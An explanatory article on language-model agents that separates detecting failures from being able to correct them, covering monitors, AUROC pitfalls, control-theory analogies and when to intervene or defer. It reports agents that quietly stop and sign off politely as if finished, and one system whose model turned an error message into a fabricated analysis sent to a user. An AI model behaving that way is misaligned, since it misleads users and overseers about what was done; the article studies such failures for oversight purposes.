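# Detectable and correctable failures in language-model agents: when an intervention can change the outcome

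## What is the difference between detecting a failure and being able to correct it?

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps. It calls a tool, such as a database search or a payment service, reads the result, and chooses the next call. With an ordinary chatbot, a person reads the answer and decides what to do with it, but an agent can mistakenly send a payment, delete files or email the wrong address before anyone checks. Developers therefore put a lot of effort into detecting when an agent is about to fail. Detection helps only if a person or program can still change the outcome, which detection alone does not guarantee.

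A run, or trajectory, is the full sequence of an agent's steps on one task, and a prefix is the part completed so far. The model can reach the database only through the harness, a surrounding program that supplies the tools, context and rules and carries out or refuses the actions the model requests. A monitor is any program or model that scores a run for risk or failure while it is in progress, such as a second language model that reads the transcript or a short rule that compares two numbers. An intervention is any action taken instead of letting the agent continue, such as a warning, a rollback to an earlier step, a restart, a handoff to a person or a stop.

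Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour, flags anomalies, and then either halts the run or escalates to human oversight. Both responses can prevent harm, but halting leaves the task unfinished, and escalating gets it done only if the person alerted has a way to complete it.

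A failure is detectable if some available signal distinguishes it from success before or as it happens. It is correctable if some available intervention, applied in time, would turn it into a success often enough to justify using it. In ordinary life, some failures are only detectable, some are only correctable, some are both, and some are neither.

| | An available intervention would fix it | No available intervention would fix it |
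|---|---|---|
| A signal gives it away | The lid rattles on a pot that is about to boil over, and the cook turns down the heat. | A traveller stuck on the motorway sees from the clock that her flight will leave without her. |
| No signal gives it away | The battery in an alarm clock will die at four in the morning. A new one would solve it, but at bedtime the clock looks fine. | A vase has cracked inside a sealed parcel. The box looks sound, and a courier who did know could not mend the vase. |

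The alarm clock's failure is correctable even though nobody knows there is anything to correct, because someone can change the battery every January whether or not it is low. Similarly, an agent's harness can require an identity check before every refund, though this also slows down the refunds that were fine.

Ruddell (2026) separates detectability from correctability in much the same way in *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, a preprint on six small models. Ruddell uses this distinction to sort pairs of model and task into four regimes.

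### A refund to the wrong customer

Ana Ruiz writes to an online shop that order 5518, a €40 kettle, arrived broken, and asks for her money back. The shop's agent reads the message, searches the customer database for her name, gets two results and opens the first, which belongs to a different Ana Ruiz. She also bought a kettle, under order 7203, so the record looks plausible. The agent's next call will refund €40 to the card on that record.

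At this point no money has moved. A monitor can compare the order number in the message with the one in the open record, find the mismatch, and flag the run with near certainty. The mistake is also easy to correct. The harness can return the mismatch to the agent as an error or roll the run back to the search results, where the right record is next on the list.

Now suppose the refund goes out. The failure is, if anything, easier to detect, because the payment confirmation shows a card that does not belong to the customer who wrote in, but there are fewer ways to correct it. A warning in the agent's context can't bring the €40 back, and Partnership on AI lists financial transactions among the irreversible actions, along with deleting data and sending communications. The agent can still open the right record and send a second refund. Whether that counts as a correction depends on how the shop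 defined the task. If the task was to get this customer her €40, the failure is still correctable, though the shop loses €40. If the task was to refund her and nobody else, the agent can no longer succeed with the tools it has.

In another version, the refund is still pending, but Ana Ruiz bought her kettle through a partner site and the shop's database has no record of her. The search still returns two customers with her name, and neither is the right one. Everything the agent has read and done up to this step is identical to the correctable case, so the monitor finds the same mismatch and gives the same score. The score is right in both cases, because the run fails if the agent carries on. Here, though, a warning sends the agent to the second record, which is also wrong, and a restart leads back to the same two customers.

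The two cases have the same failure probability, meaning the chance that the run fails if the agent is left to continue, but opposite prospects of repair. They differ in a database row that the agent has not yet opened. Even a very good monitor could not tell them apart from the prefix, because the prefix does not contain that information. To find out whether a repair would work, someone has to open the second record or try the intervention.

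Small changes to the story give the other cases in the table. If the customer leaves out her order number, the monitor has nothing to compare and misses the mistake, though the agent can still easily open the right record. If the shop's only record of her purchase shows €30 when she paid €40, nothing the agent can read contradicts that figure, and none of its tools can find the true price.

### By these means, from this point

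Calling the missing record "uncorrectable" was too strong. An employee with a login to the partner site could find the order in about a minute. If that employee is counted as an available intervention, the failure becomes correctable, even though the model, the run and the monitor are unchanged. Whether a failure is uncorrectable therefore depends on which interventions are allowed and the point from which they can be used. Anyone who makes the claim should also say how much time and money they allowed for the correction.

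A handoff to an employee can come too late because the agent keeps acting while the employee decides. If the refund call follows two seconds after the search and the employee needs ten minutes to answer, the handoff works only if the harness holds the call until then. Holding the call doesn't correct the failure itself, but it means the failure can still be corrected.

Cost can also determine whether an intervention is worthwhile. Suppose that a restart under human supervision rescues nine such runs in ten and costs the shop €6 each time. That is worth paying to protect a €40 refund, but not a €3 one. The shop also has to count the runs that were going well until someone interrupted them, so the decision depends on the intervention advantage, which is the expected result of intervening minus the expected result of continuing from the same state.

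A language model usually samples its output at random from a range of likely continuations, so the same warning at the same step may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Correctability is therefore the rate at which an intervention works. Controllability here means how much the available interventions can change the outcome from a given state.

An intervention can also contain a failure, preventing the harm without making the task succeed. In the missing-record example, if the harness refuses the refund call, the stranger gets no money, but neither does the customer. Correcting the failure would mean completing the task. With the shop's own tools, containment is easy in that state, but correction is impossible.

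Undoing a failure is different from both detecting and correcting it. Once the money has gone to the stranger, the shop can ask the bank to recall the payment or ask her to send it back. Either may work, but only after the harm has happened, and both depend on people who had no part in the run. Partnership on AI's report combines correcting and undoing when it defines reversibility as how easily a failure can be "corrected or undone". That definition may be good enough for judging how dangerous an action is, but not for judging an intervention. If a vendor claims that its monitor stopped nine in ten wrong refunds, it could mean that nine customers got their money or that they only got an apology.

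### Observability and controllability in control theory

Control engineers have a precise version of this distinction. Kalman's *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960) calls a state of a system controllable if some control signal can bring the system from that state to its resting point in a finite time. The counterpart for measurement is observability. A system is completely observable if a finite stretch of its output is enough to work out every internal variable. A system that is not completely observable has modes of behaviour that cannot be determined by measuring the available outputs (Gilbert, 1963).

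For a linear system with constant coefficients, both properties come down to a calculation. Such a system obeys

dx/dt = Fx + Gu,  y = Hx

where x is the state (a list of n numbers), u is the input that the engineer chooses, and y is what the instruments show. The matrix F describes how the state moves when left alone, G how the input enters, and H how the state shows up in the measurements. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, gives a test for each property. The system is completely controllable exactly when

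rank [G, FG, F²G, …, Fⁿ⁻¹G] = n

The columns of G are the directions in which the input pushes the state directly. The columns of FG are the directions into which the system's own motion then carries that push, and so on up the list. The rank counts how many of these directions are independent. If there are fewer than n, some combination of the state variables lies beyond the reach of every possible input. The test for observability has the same form, with the transposes of H and F in place of G and F:

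rank [Hᵀ, FᵀHᵀ, …, (Fᵀ)ⁿ⁻¹Hᵀ] = n

H does not appear in the first test, so no number of added sensors will make the system more controllable. G likewise does not appear in the second test.

Kalman's own example is a circuit with an inductor and a capacitor. The input u is a voltage and the measured output y is the current into the circuit. Write x₁ for the magnetic flux in the inductor and x₂ for the charge on the capacitor. With the component values all set to 1, the equations are

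dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u,  dx₂/dt = −x₂ + u,  y = x₁ − x₂ + u

Now describe the same circuit by half the sum of the two variables, p = (x₁ + x₂)/2, and half their difference, q = (x₁ − x₂)/2. The equations become

dp/dt = −p + u,  dq/dt = −q,  y = 2q + u

The voltage affects flux and charge equally, so it cancels out of their difference, q. Anyone who knows the voltage and current can compute q exactly but can't control it. The voltage does change p, but p has no effect on the current. The rank test confirms that the system is not completely controllable, because G is the column (1, 1) and FG is the column (−1, −1), which give only one of the two independent directions required.

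In this circuit q decays by itself, so it does no harm that we can't control it. If we reverse the sign of the first term in each of the two original equations, q grows instead. The meter then shows the growth at every moment, but no voltage can slow it, as in the example of the traveller on the motorway.

Kalman also proved that every linear system can be divided into four parts, according to whether each part is controllable and whether it is observable. This is the mathematical form of the two-by-two table above. An outside test that starts the system from rest, feeds in inputs and records outputs can identify only the part that is both controllable and observable.

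The two properties are also independent in agents, since this requires only that sensing and acting use different channels. The test does not carry over, because nobody has an F, G and H for a language model, let alone for a language model together with a shop's database and a bank. The system is also neither linear nor deterministic, and Kalman wrote in 1960 that only fragmentary results existed for stochastic and non-linear systems. Formal controllability for generative models needs its own definitions.

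Time is another difference. Kalman showed that a completely controllable system in continuous time can return to rest in an arbitrarily short time if the strength of the input is unlimited. An agent's supervisor can intervene only in limited ways, so Kalman's result for inputs of limited strength is a closer match. If the system is unstable in some direction, a limited input can bring it back only from a bounded region in that direction. A sent refund resembles a state outside that region, though an agent may cross the boundary with a single tool call, and there is no formula for where the boundary lies.

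### Controllability in road-vehicle safety

The other, more practical ancestor is ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), part of a taxonomy for automated mobility, gives the standard's definition of controllability as the ability to avoid a specified harm through the timely reactions of the persons involved, possibly with support from external measures. Engineers who follow the standard rate each hazard for the severity of the possible injuries, for exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter) and for controllability. Together, these ratings determine how strict the safety requirements are.

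Controllability has four levels, C0 to C3. According to the consultancy Kugler Maag, engineers judge it by the abilities of average drivers, but they also count reactions by other people, such as a pedestrian who jumps out of the way. Two equally severe faults in equally common situations can therefore have different requirements because people can react in time to only one of them. Similarly, someone can stop a refund while it is still pending but not after it has gone out.

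The comparison fails for agents in three ways. First, the vehicle rating covers avoiding harm, not completing the journey. A driver who gets a failing car onto the hard shoulder has controlled the hazard but has not reached their destination. This is containment in the terms used above, and a hazard can have the best possible rating even when the task has no chance of success.

The rating also assumes that a person is there to react, but many agent runs have nobody watching. The car industry has had the same problem with automated driving. *Controllability and Driving Automation*, a paper on applying such standards to automated vehicles, explains that when no human can intervene, engineers can either treat the hazard as uncontrollable, which leads to very strict requirements, or classify the risk by another method and no longer conform to the standard. The paper proposes changing the definition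 to cover this case.

The last difference is whose reaction is being rated. Researchers can study average drivers, but even for them, *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a report for the US road-safety agency, concluded that data from purpose-built experiments could improve the ratings of exposure and controllability. With an agent, many interventions have to pass through the same model that made the mistake. For example, a warning about the order number is added to that model's context as more text. The model may then switch to the right record, or it may apologise and still send the refund to the stranger. A correction rate measured on one model also may not hold for its successor.

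## How are agent failures detected, and what does a good detection score show?

In the refund example, the monitor was a rule that compared two order numbers. Few failures can be detected by such a direct comparison, so most monitors estimate the risk of failure from less direct evidence. The four main kinds differ in the inputs they use.

The monitors that need the least compute use step telemetry, the harness's record of what the agent has done. It includes how many steps the agent has taken, how long its messages are, how often a tool returned an error and whether the agent keeps making the same call. A simple classifier can turn these measurements into a risk score.

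Another option is to give the transcript to a second language model, usually called a judge or critic, and ask whether the run is going wrong. A judge can process the content, so it might flag a refund to the wrong Ana Ruiz even if nobody wrote a rule for that mistake. However, each check requires an extra model call, and the judge has access only to what is in the transcript.

A developer can also ask the agent how confident it is that it will succeed, but the estimate comes from the same model that made the mistake. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) cites earlier work in which models critiqued and revised their own answers to school maths problems without outside feedback, and the revised answers were less accurate than the first ones.

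The last kind is a probe, which reads the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers usually train a probe on runs whose outcome they know. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built a related monitor that needs no examples of failure. They recorded the activations just before each action in successful runs, and took the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every number in the list. In a new run, the score of step t is

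z_t = ‖(h_t − μ)/σ‖₂ / √d

where h_t is the list of activations before step t and d is the length of the list. The score is roughly the number of standard deviations between this step and a typical step of a successful run. The run as a whole gets the score of its most unusual step.

### AUROC and calibration

Researchers usually grade monitors by AUROC, the chance that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one. Suppose a monitor scores five runs. The three that fail get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the two that succeed get 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a failure with a success, and the failure has the higher score in every pair except 0.3 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Ties count as half, so a monitor that gives every run the same score has an AUROC of 0.5.

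AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If we divide all five by ten, it is still 0.83, although the highest predicted chance of failure is now only 9%. A monitor is well calibrated if its scores match the actual failure rates, so that about 80% of the runs it scores at 0.8 fail, about 30% of those at 0.3, and so on. A well-calibrated monitor can still be useless for ranking. If 30% of all runs fail and every run gets a score of 0.3, calibration is perfect but the AUROC is 0.5.

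AUROC also doesn't show how many of a monitor's alarms will be false, because that depends on how common failures are. At one setting, a combined monitor that Naagarajan and Streif tested caught 63% of failures and wrongly flagged 10% of successes. In 1,000 runs with 50 failures, it would raise about 32 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about one alarm in four would be correct. With only ten failures, the AUROC would be the same, but there would be about six correct alarms and 99 false ones. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for people to review rather than replace the review.

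### Telling hard tasks from failing runs

Suppose the shop's agent handles two types of request, ten times each. It fails once when changing a delivery address and eight times when refunding an order from the partner site. The monitor's score depends only on the type of request, not on anything the agent does. Every address change scores 0.1 and every partner refund scores 0.8.

There are nine failures and eleven successes, which makes 99 pairs:

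- In 72 pairs, a failed refund is compared with a successful address change, and the monitor ranks them correctly.
- In 25 pairs, both runs had the same request, so their scores are tied.
- In the last two pairs, a failed address change is compared with a successful refund, and the monitor gets the order wrong.

The AUROC is (72 + 12.5)/99, or 0.85. The monitor is also perfectly calibrated. But an employee can't use it to tell whether the refund now in progress is going wrong, because it gives the same score, 0.8, to the eight attempts that fail and the two that succeed. On either request alone, its AUROC is 0.5.

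The 0.85 is called the pooled AUROC, and the 0.5 is the within-task AUROC. They are related by

A_pool = w·A_within + (1 − w)·A_cross

where A_cross is the AUROC over pairs from different tasks and w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. Here w is 25/99, or about a quarter. It shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. With 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, it can be below 0.1%, at which point the pooled figure contains almost no information about whether the monitor can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

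Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, measured how much this matters. They analysed over 160,000 recorded runs, mostly of coding agents, from public collections in which the same model attempted the same task several times. Their within-task comparisons hold the task and the model fixed. The table gives their results for the largest collection, 80,036 runs by three Llama models.

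| What the monitor uses | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the task, ignoring the current run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The monitor that uses no information from the run has by far the best pooled score. Papers often report a pooled AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94 for their monitors, so a score in that range is no evidence that a monitor uses information from the run.

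Other groups' monitors showed the same pattern. EarlyEval, a released system for predicting failure early, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC was necessarily 0.5 at that point, and was still between 0.49 and 0.52 after one step. Linear probes on the activations of two open models had average within-task AUROCs of 0.509 and 0.513 over the first ten turns. However, a probe on the activations could identify almost perfectly which code repository the agent was working on, which is useful for guessing how hard the task is.

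Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues leave open the possibility that runs contain some early warning. For one of the two probed models, they could rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weak signal of 0.53. The signal also grew as runs went on, and not just because short runs dropped out of the sample. Among runs of at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, though a later warning leaves less time to act on it.

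Failures were harder to detect in stronger models. In a collection with 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models differ in more than ability, so ability may not be the cause. Still, a monitor that works in tests on a small open model may not work on a better one.

Another problem with some published scores is that researchers tested the monitor at a set fraction of each run, such as 25%, and nobody knows where that point is until the run has ended. Failed and successful runs differ in length, so the checkpoint's position reveals information about the outcome. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a monitor called Automata, its pooled AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark and 0.566 at a fixed turn that came after about as much of the run.

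### Long runs and last steps

A monitor can use shortcuts other than task difficulty. Naagarajan and Streif looked at others in simulated customer-service work for an airline and a shop, where an agent often stops before the task is done, reports no error and signs off politely. Counting the steps gave an AUROC of 0.716, and transcript length gave 0.640. Their activation monitor did better, at 0.787, but these figures are all pooled, so task difficulty may account for some of its score. When they removed every run with a tool error, leaving only the most silent failures, the monitor's AUROC fell to 0.624.

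The judge, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, did worst. It labeled 99% of the runs failures, and ranking the runs by the probability it assigned to failure gave an AUROC of 0.433, slightly worse than guessing. Success on the benchmark depends on the final state of the database, and a successful run can end with the same polite handoff as a failed one, so the transcript often doesn't show whether the run succeeded. This result comes from one judge with one prompt, and a judge with access to the database might do much better.

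Some monitors are also designed to identify the step where a run went wrong, which would help in deciding how far to roll it back. On three sets of runs by Llama agents, always choosing the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. This was more accurate than every method that analyzed the run's contents, including a GPT-4o judge.

The rule does well because of how the benchmark labels failures. Naagarajan and Streif replay a failed run on a copy of the database and check after each step whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. The decisive step is the first one after which they cannot. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step. In the others, the agent gave up while the goal was still achievable, so by convention the benchmark labels the point where it gave up as the decisive step, and that point is nearly always at the end of the run.

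On 38 failures where replay had confirmed the decisive step, the best rule based on position alone was right 44.2% of the time. The runs were so short that random guessing would have been right 42.5% of the time. The convention that giving up counts as the decisive step also explains part of the judge's poor result. After Naagarajan and Streif told an open judge about this convention, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of runs, though always naming the last step was still slightly more accurate.

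The replay result is more encouraging for correction than for detection. In 530 of the 596 failures, the agent's actions had not made success impossible. But the replay uses the correct actions from the benchmark's answer key, so it doesn't show that the same agent would have succeeded with a warning.

### Disagreement about when to interrupt

A monitor that predicts failure must also decide when to intervene. It could be trained to match where people say they would interrupt, but this works only if people agree. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026), three annotators reviewed the 56 actions of one coding agent's run, using the same written instructions to mark where the agent should pause, reflect or clarify something.

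The three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 of the 56 actions, and no action was flagged by all three. Their agreement was 0.047 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. On Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for pairs, the best pair reached 0.349 and the worst pair scored below zero. One annotator had first flagged 53 actions, and Modgil discarded those labels and asked for a second attempt with clearer instructions.

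One run and three annotators are too few to establish how much annotators disagree in general. The agent in this run also struggled for a while and then fixed the bug, so nobody could check whether a flagged action would have led to failure. The annotators were in effect guessing at the intervention advantage, which they couldn't observe from this run.

Language models were no more consistent. gpt-5.4-mini never called for an interruption. The larger gpt-5.4 almost never did when it saw only the agent's last three thoughts, but called for reflection on 32% of actions when it saw the whole run so far. Claude flagged 6 actions for reflection in one test and 13 in another with the same setup. A score for how well any of these judges matches one annotator therefore means little.

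Modgil also tested an alarm based on a simulated frustration level, which rose with the agent's setbacks and triggered a pause above 0.7. In all five runs, the level passed 0.7 by action 21 and stayed above it, so the alarm went off on between 39% and 80% of all actions. The level could only rise because the software had no way to register recovery and the built-in decay never ran. The first version of the paper attributed the persistently high level to agents that never recover, which an erratum in the second version corrects. The reported alarm rates are accurate, but they reflect these software faults rather than the agents' behavior.

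### Failures that leave no trace

Some failed runs contain no sign of the mistake. Hegde had LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small and fairly old model, solve school maths problems, and checked every equation in its working with a computer algebra program. The program located a false equation in only 32.9% of the failed attempts, and every equation in the rest was true.

For example, in one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, earning $18. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. Each calculation is correct, but the model should not have multiplied the number of eggs laid by the number Janet eats. Hegde's detector, which combined equation checks with other features of the written working, had a respectable AUROC of 0.741. Yet it flagged only 12% of the attempts that correctly carried out a wrong plan, compared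 with 18.3% of the correct attempts.

To catch these cases, Hegde looked for evidence outside the written working. The method changes one number in the question, recalculates the answer using the model's written steps, and then asks the model the changed question. If the two answers differ, the method rejects the attempt. It rejected 83.6% of wrong attempts, but also 45.5% of correct ones, partly because the model often got the changed question wrong. Like opening the second customer record in the refund example, asking the changed question produces information that the original run did not contain. These were single answers from a weak model, and stronger models or agents with tools may have a different mix of failures.

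An agent can also turn an error into something that looks like normal output. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, calls such failures "fail-plausible" and describes several from a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. In one, a malformed character in a web page cut a request short, and the server returned an error. A logging mistake then saved the error message where the next step expected research notes. The language model, asked to find themes in the notes, wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest.

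No alarm went off because every component had worked as intended. The most important part of the repair was changing one command so that it sent error messages to a separate channel. Anyone who knew about the failure could have corrected it easily.

Wu documented 22 silent failures over eight weeks, including four fabrications of this kind. They lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. People noticed about 70% of the failures by reading the system's output, while over 4,000 automated tests mostly kept passing. Wu included only failures that the automated checks had missed, so the figures don't show how often such checks work. The failures also all came from a single system, and its own operators classified them.

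The checks can also fail silently. In Wu's system, 67 of them ran an empty piece of code for months and reported a pass each time. Wu found this by deliberately introducing a fault that one of the checks should have caught, and now tests every new check this way.

### What a score says about acting

A pooled AUROC is useful for some decisions. A monitor that can identify hard tasks can help a developer decide which tasks to attempt or which model to assign to them. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated this by replaying recorded runs under a fixed budget of tokens, the units of text that models process. With 2 million tokens, taking tasks in turn solved 53, while choosing them by estimated chance of success and token use solved 162.

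Stopping runs that looked likely to fail was much less useful than choosing tasks well. With a monitor that predicted the outcome after five turns, the stopping policy solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks, depending on the budget. Adding the monitor to the task-choosing policy made no clear difference.

The team then simulated monitors of different quality. Stopping runs early began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they had tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55. In another collection, even a perfect monitor didn't help with budgets of up to 10 million tokens, though it did at 25 million. These thresholds apply to stopping runs to save tokens, and other interventions would have different ones.

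Neither kind of AUROC measures what happens after a failure is flagged. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a critic that predicted failures well on recorded runs but could lower the success rate when it was allowed to interrupt. Hegde's results show how this can happen. The detector flagged 540 of 1,319 answers, of which 473 (87.6%) were wrong. When the model retried the flagged questions, it fixed 58 of the wrong answers but changed 50 of the 67 right ones to wrong, for a net gain of eight. Hegde estimates that a perfect detector would have gained about 66 with the same number of retries and the same rate of fixing wrong answers.

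## When is intervening better than letting the agent continue?

Hegde's retries achieved little even though most of the flagged answers were wrong, so a developer has to compare retrying with leaving the answer alone. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this comparison as a criterion and measures how much worse a supervisor does when it acts on the risk of failure instead.

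### The value of each action

A controller is the program that chooses what happens next in a run. At each step it has the prefix h and a list of available actions, such as continuing, handing the task to a stronger model, or quitting. If it takes action a, the run ends with some utility U_a(h), a number that combines how well the task went with what it cost. Since outcomes vary between attempts, the value of an action is its average utility from that prefix:

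Q_a(h) = E[U_a(h) | h]

This gives exact definitions of failure probability and intervention advantage:

p_fail(h) = Pr(U_continue(h) ≤ 0 | h)

τ_i(h) = Q_i(h) − Q_continue(h)

The failure probability depends only on what happens if the agent continues, not on the intervention i. If the only choice is between continuing and i, the controller should intervene whenever τ_i(h) is positive. With more actions available, it should take the one with the highest Q. The utility already includes the costs, so the controller should not subtract them again.

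*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026), a survey that uses the same definition of advantage, compares an agent that opens the wrong file with one that emails the wrong person. The two runs may be equally likely to fail, but the first mistake is easier to undo because the agent can close the file.

The value of continuing also depends on what the controller can do later. One more step is less risky if the controller can still hand off the task afterwards than if the agent must then work alone to the end. When Zhang and colleagues collect data, "continue" means that the agent works alone to the end.

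### Two states with the same risk

In the refund example, the right record was second on the list in one version and missing from the database in the other, and the prefixes were identical. Suppose the customer in the second version mentions that she ordered through a partner site. The prefixes now differ, but a monitor that compares order numbers still gives both runs the same score. Call the first state A and the second B, and assume they are equally common.

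A correct refund is worth 1, a failure −1, and quitting 0. The controller can also hand the run to a stronger model, which subtracts 0.05 from the payoff. If the agent continues, it fails with probability 0.8 in both state A and state B. The stronger model succeeds with probability 0.9 in A but 0.1 in B.

| Action | Value in A | Value in B |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.60 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.60 |
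| Hand off | 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.75 | 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = −0.85 |
| Quit | 0 | 0 |

Handing off has an advantage over continuing of 1.35 in state A and −0.25 in state B. A controller that can tell the states apart hands off in A and quits in B, which is worth (0.75 + 0)/2 = 0.375 on average. A controller with only the shared score must do the same thing in both. Continuing is worth −0.60, handing off averages −0.05, and quitting is worth 0, so it always quits. Half of these customers then go without a refund that the stronger model would probably have handled correctly.

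The loss from the shared score depends on the mix of states. If 90% of the runs were in state A, the controller would hand off every time and get 0.59, not far below the 0.675 it would get if it could tell A from B. The loss is largest, at about 0.40, when 53% of the runs are in A, because handing off and quitting then have the same expected value.

### What a summary has to preserve

A controller could use a risk score, the agent's stated confidence, or a short list of measurements as a summary of the run. Zhang and colleagues call a summary g(h) sufficient for control if some rule that uses only g(h) picks a best action in every state, except for a set of states with probability zero. If the only actions are continuing and one intervention, the summary only has to determine whether the advantage is positive or negative, because when the advantage is zero, either action is equally good.

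For a summary that is not sufficient, they measure the loss by comparing two averages:

V* = E[max_a Q_a(h)]

V_g = E[max_a E[Q_a(h) | g(h)]]

Gap(g) = V* − V_g

We get V* by choosing the best action in each state and then averaging over states. We get V_g by averaging each action's value over the states that share a summary and then choosing the best action for that summary. The gap, V* − V_g, is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the summary is sufficient. In the example, V* is 0.375 and V_g is 0, so the gap is 0.375. Better estimates of the failure probability would not reduce it, because the calculation already uses the exact probabilities.

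A lower bound on the gap requires less information. Suppose one action is best by at least γ in one group of states, and a different action is best by at least γ in another. Where the two groups share a summary, any rule based on that summary is wrong at least as often as the rarer group occurs. The gap is therefore at least γ times the rarer group's share, averaged over the values of the summary. In A the handoff beats the next-best action by 0.75, and in B quitting does so by 0.60. With γ = 0.60 and a share of one half, the bound is 0.30, compared with the true gap of 0.375.

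Gap(g) covers only information that is in the prefix but missing from the summary. The gap is zero for the original pair of refund cases because their prefixes were identical.

### Why recalibration does not help a threshold rule

Developers often respond to an unreliable risk score by recalibrating it. If the correction T is strictly increasing, it keeps the scores in the same order. For any threshold t,

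T(g(h)) > T(t) exactly when g(h) > t

so every set of runs that a threshold can pick out after recalibration is one that some threshold could pick out before. States A and B had the same score, and they still have the same score if the correction moves it from 0.8 to 0.65.

Recalibration can still change decisions made with a fixed threshold. If a harness interrupts every run that scores above 0.5 and the scores are all too high, correcting them will prevent some needless interruptions, but raising the threshold would do the same. A calibrated score is more useful when the developer calculates the threshold from probabilities and the harm from each kind of error, because that calculation works only if the probabilities are right.

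### When the failure probability is enough

The oldest such calculation applies when the only alternative to acting is doing nothing. Chow (1957) treated the automatic reading of printed characters as a statistical decision, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. The result, Chow's rule, determines when to reject using no information about the state except the probability of being right.

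*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) applies it to an agent that turns clinical questions into database queries. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ, and withholding an answer to an answerable question is worth 0. If the answer is right with probability p, delivering it is worth p − (1 − p)λ, so the agent should deliver it when

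p ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the threshold for p is 0.5. If the penalty is four times the reward, the threshold is 0.8. The paper's method calibrates p first because the formula fixes the threshold in advance.

It has no such formula for stopping the agent partway. Ending a run early saves computing time if the system would have withheld the answer anyway, but stopping based on an early estimate can also end a run whose answer would have been good enough to deliver.

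Chow's rule works because the alternative has the same value in every state, so it extends to any intervention with a constant value v. When success is worth 1 and failure −1, continuing is worth 1 − 2p_fail, so the controller should intervene when p_fail is above (1 − v)/2. One special case is an intervention that always works but reduces the value by a fixed amount. In one test, Zhang and colleagues assumed a perfect answer-checker that subtracts 0.1, with a penalty of 0.5 for wrong answers. Checking is then always worth 0.9 and continuing is worth 1 − 1.5p_fail, so checking is better when p_fail is above 1/15, or about 7%.

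The value doesn't have to be constant, as long as the advantage of intervening rises steadily with risk. Lin and colleagues point out that this condition can fail in agent runs, because one high-risk run may need only a brief clarifying question while another can't be saved by any intervention. Average rates are enough to evaluate a policy of interrupting every run. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) use them to derive the failure rate above which interrupting is better than letting the agent continue.

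### Learning to defer

Machine-learning researchers faced the same problem when they built classifiers that could pass hard cases to a person. The earlier approach, rejection learning, gives the classifier a fixed penalty for every case it passes on. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the person's loss on that case and called this learning to defer.

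Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that screens for melanoma and is bad at recognising the non-pigmented kind. Under rejection learning, the model would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. They also proved that the two approaches are equivalent, with a suitable penalty, under the constant-value condition, which here means that the person's loss is the same on every case, for example because the person is always right.

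*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that if all errors are equally bad and consulting the expert has no penalty, the best rule is for the classifier to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right on that case. In state A, the agent has a 0.2 chance of success and the stronger model has a 0.9 chance, so the agent should hand over. In state B, the chances are 0.2 and 0.1, so the agent should continue. Quitting would be even better in state B, but the basic rule doesn't include that option.

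They also found that training the classifier first and adding the deferral rule afterwards can be a mistake. In their example, the expert is perfect on one group of cases, so a simple classifier does best if it ignores that group and learns only the other. A company that puts a controller around a finished language model misses the benefit of training the two together. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how other researchers have since extended the theory to several experts, which would suit a harness that can call either an employee or a stronger model.

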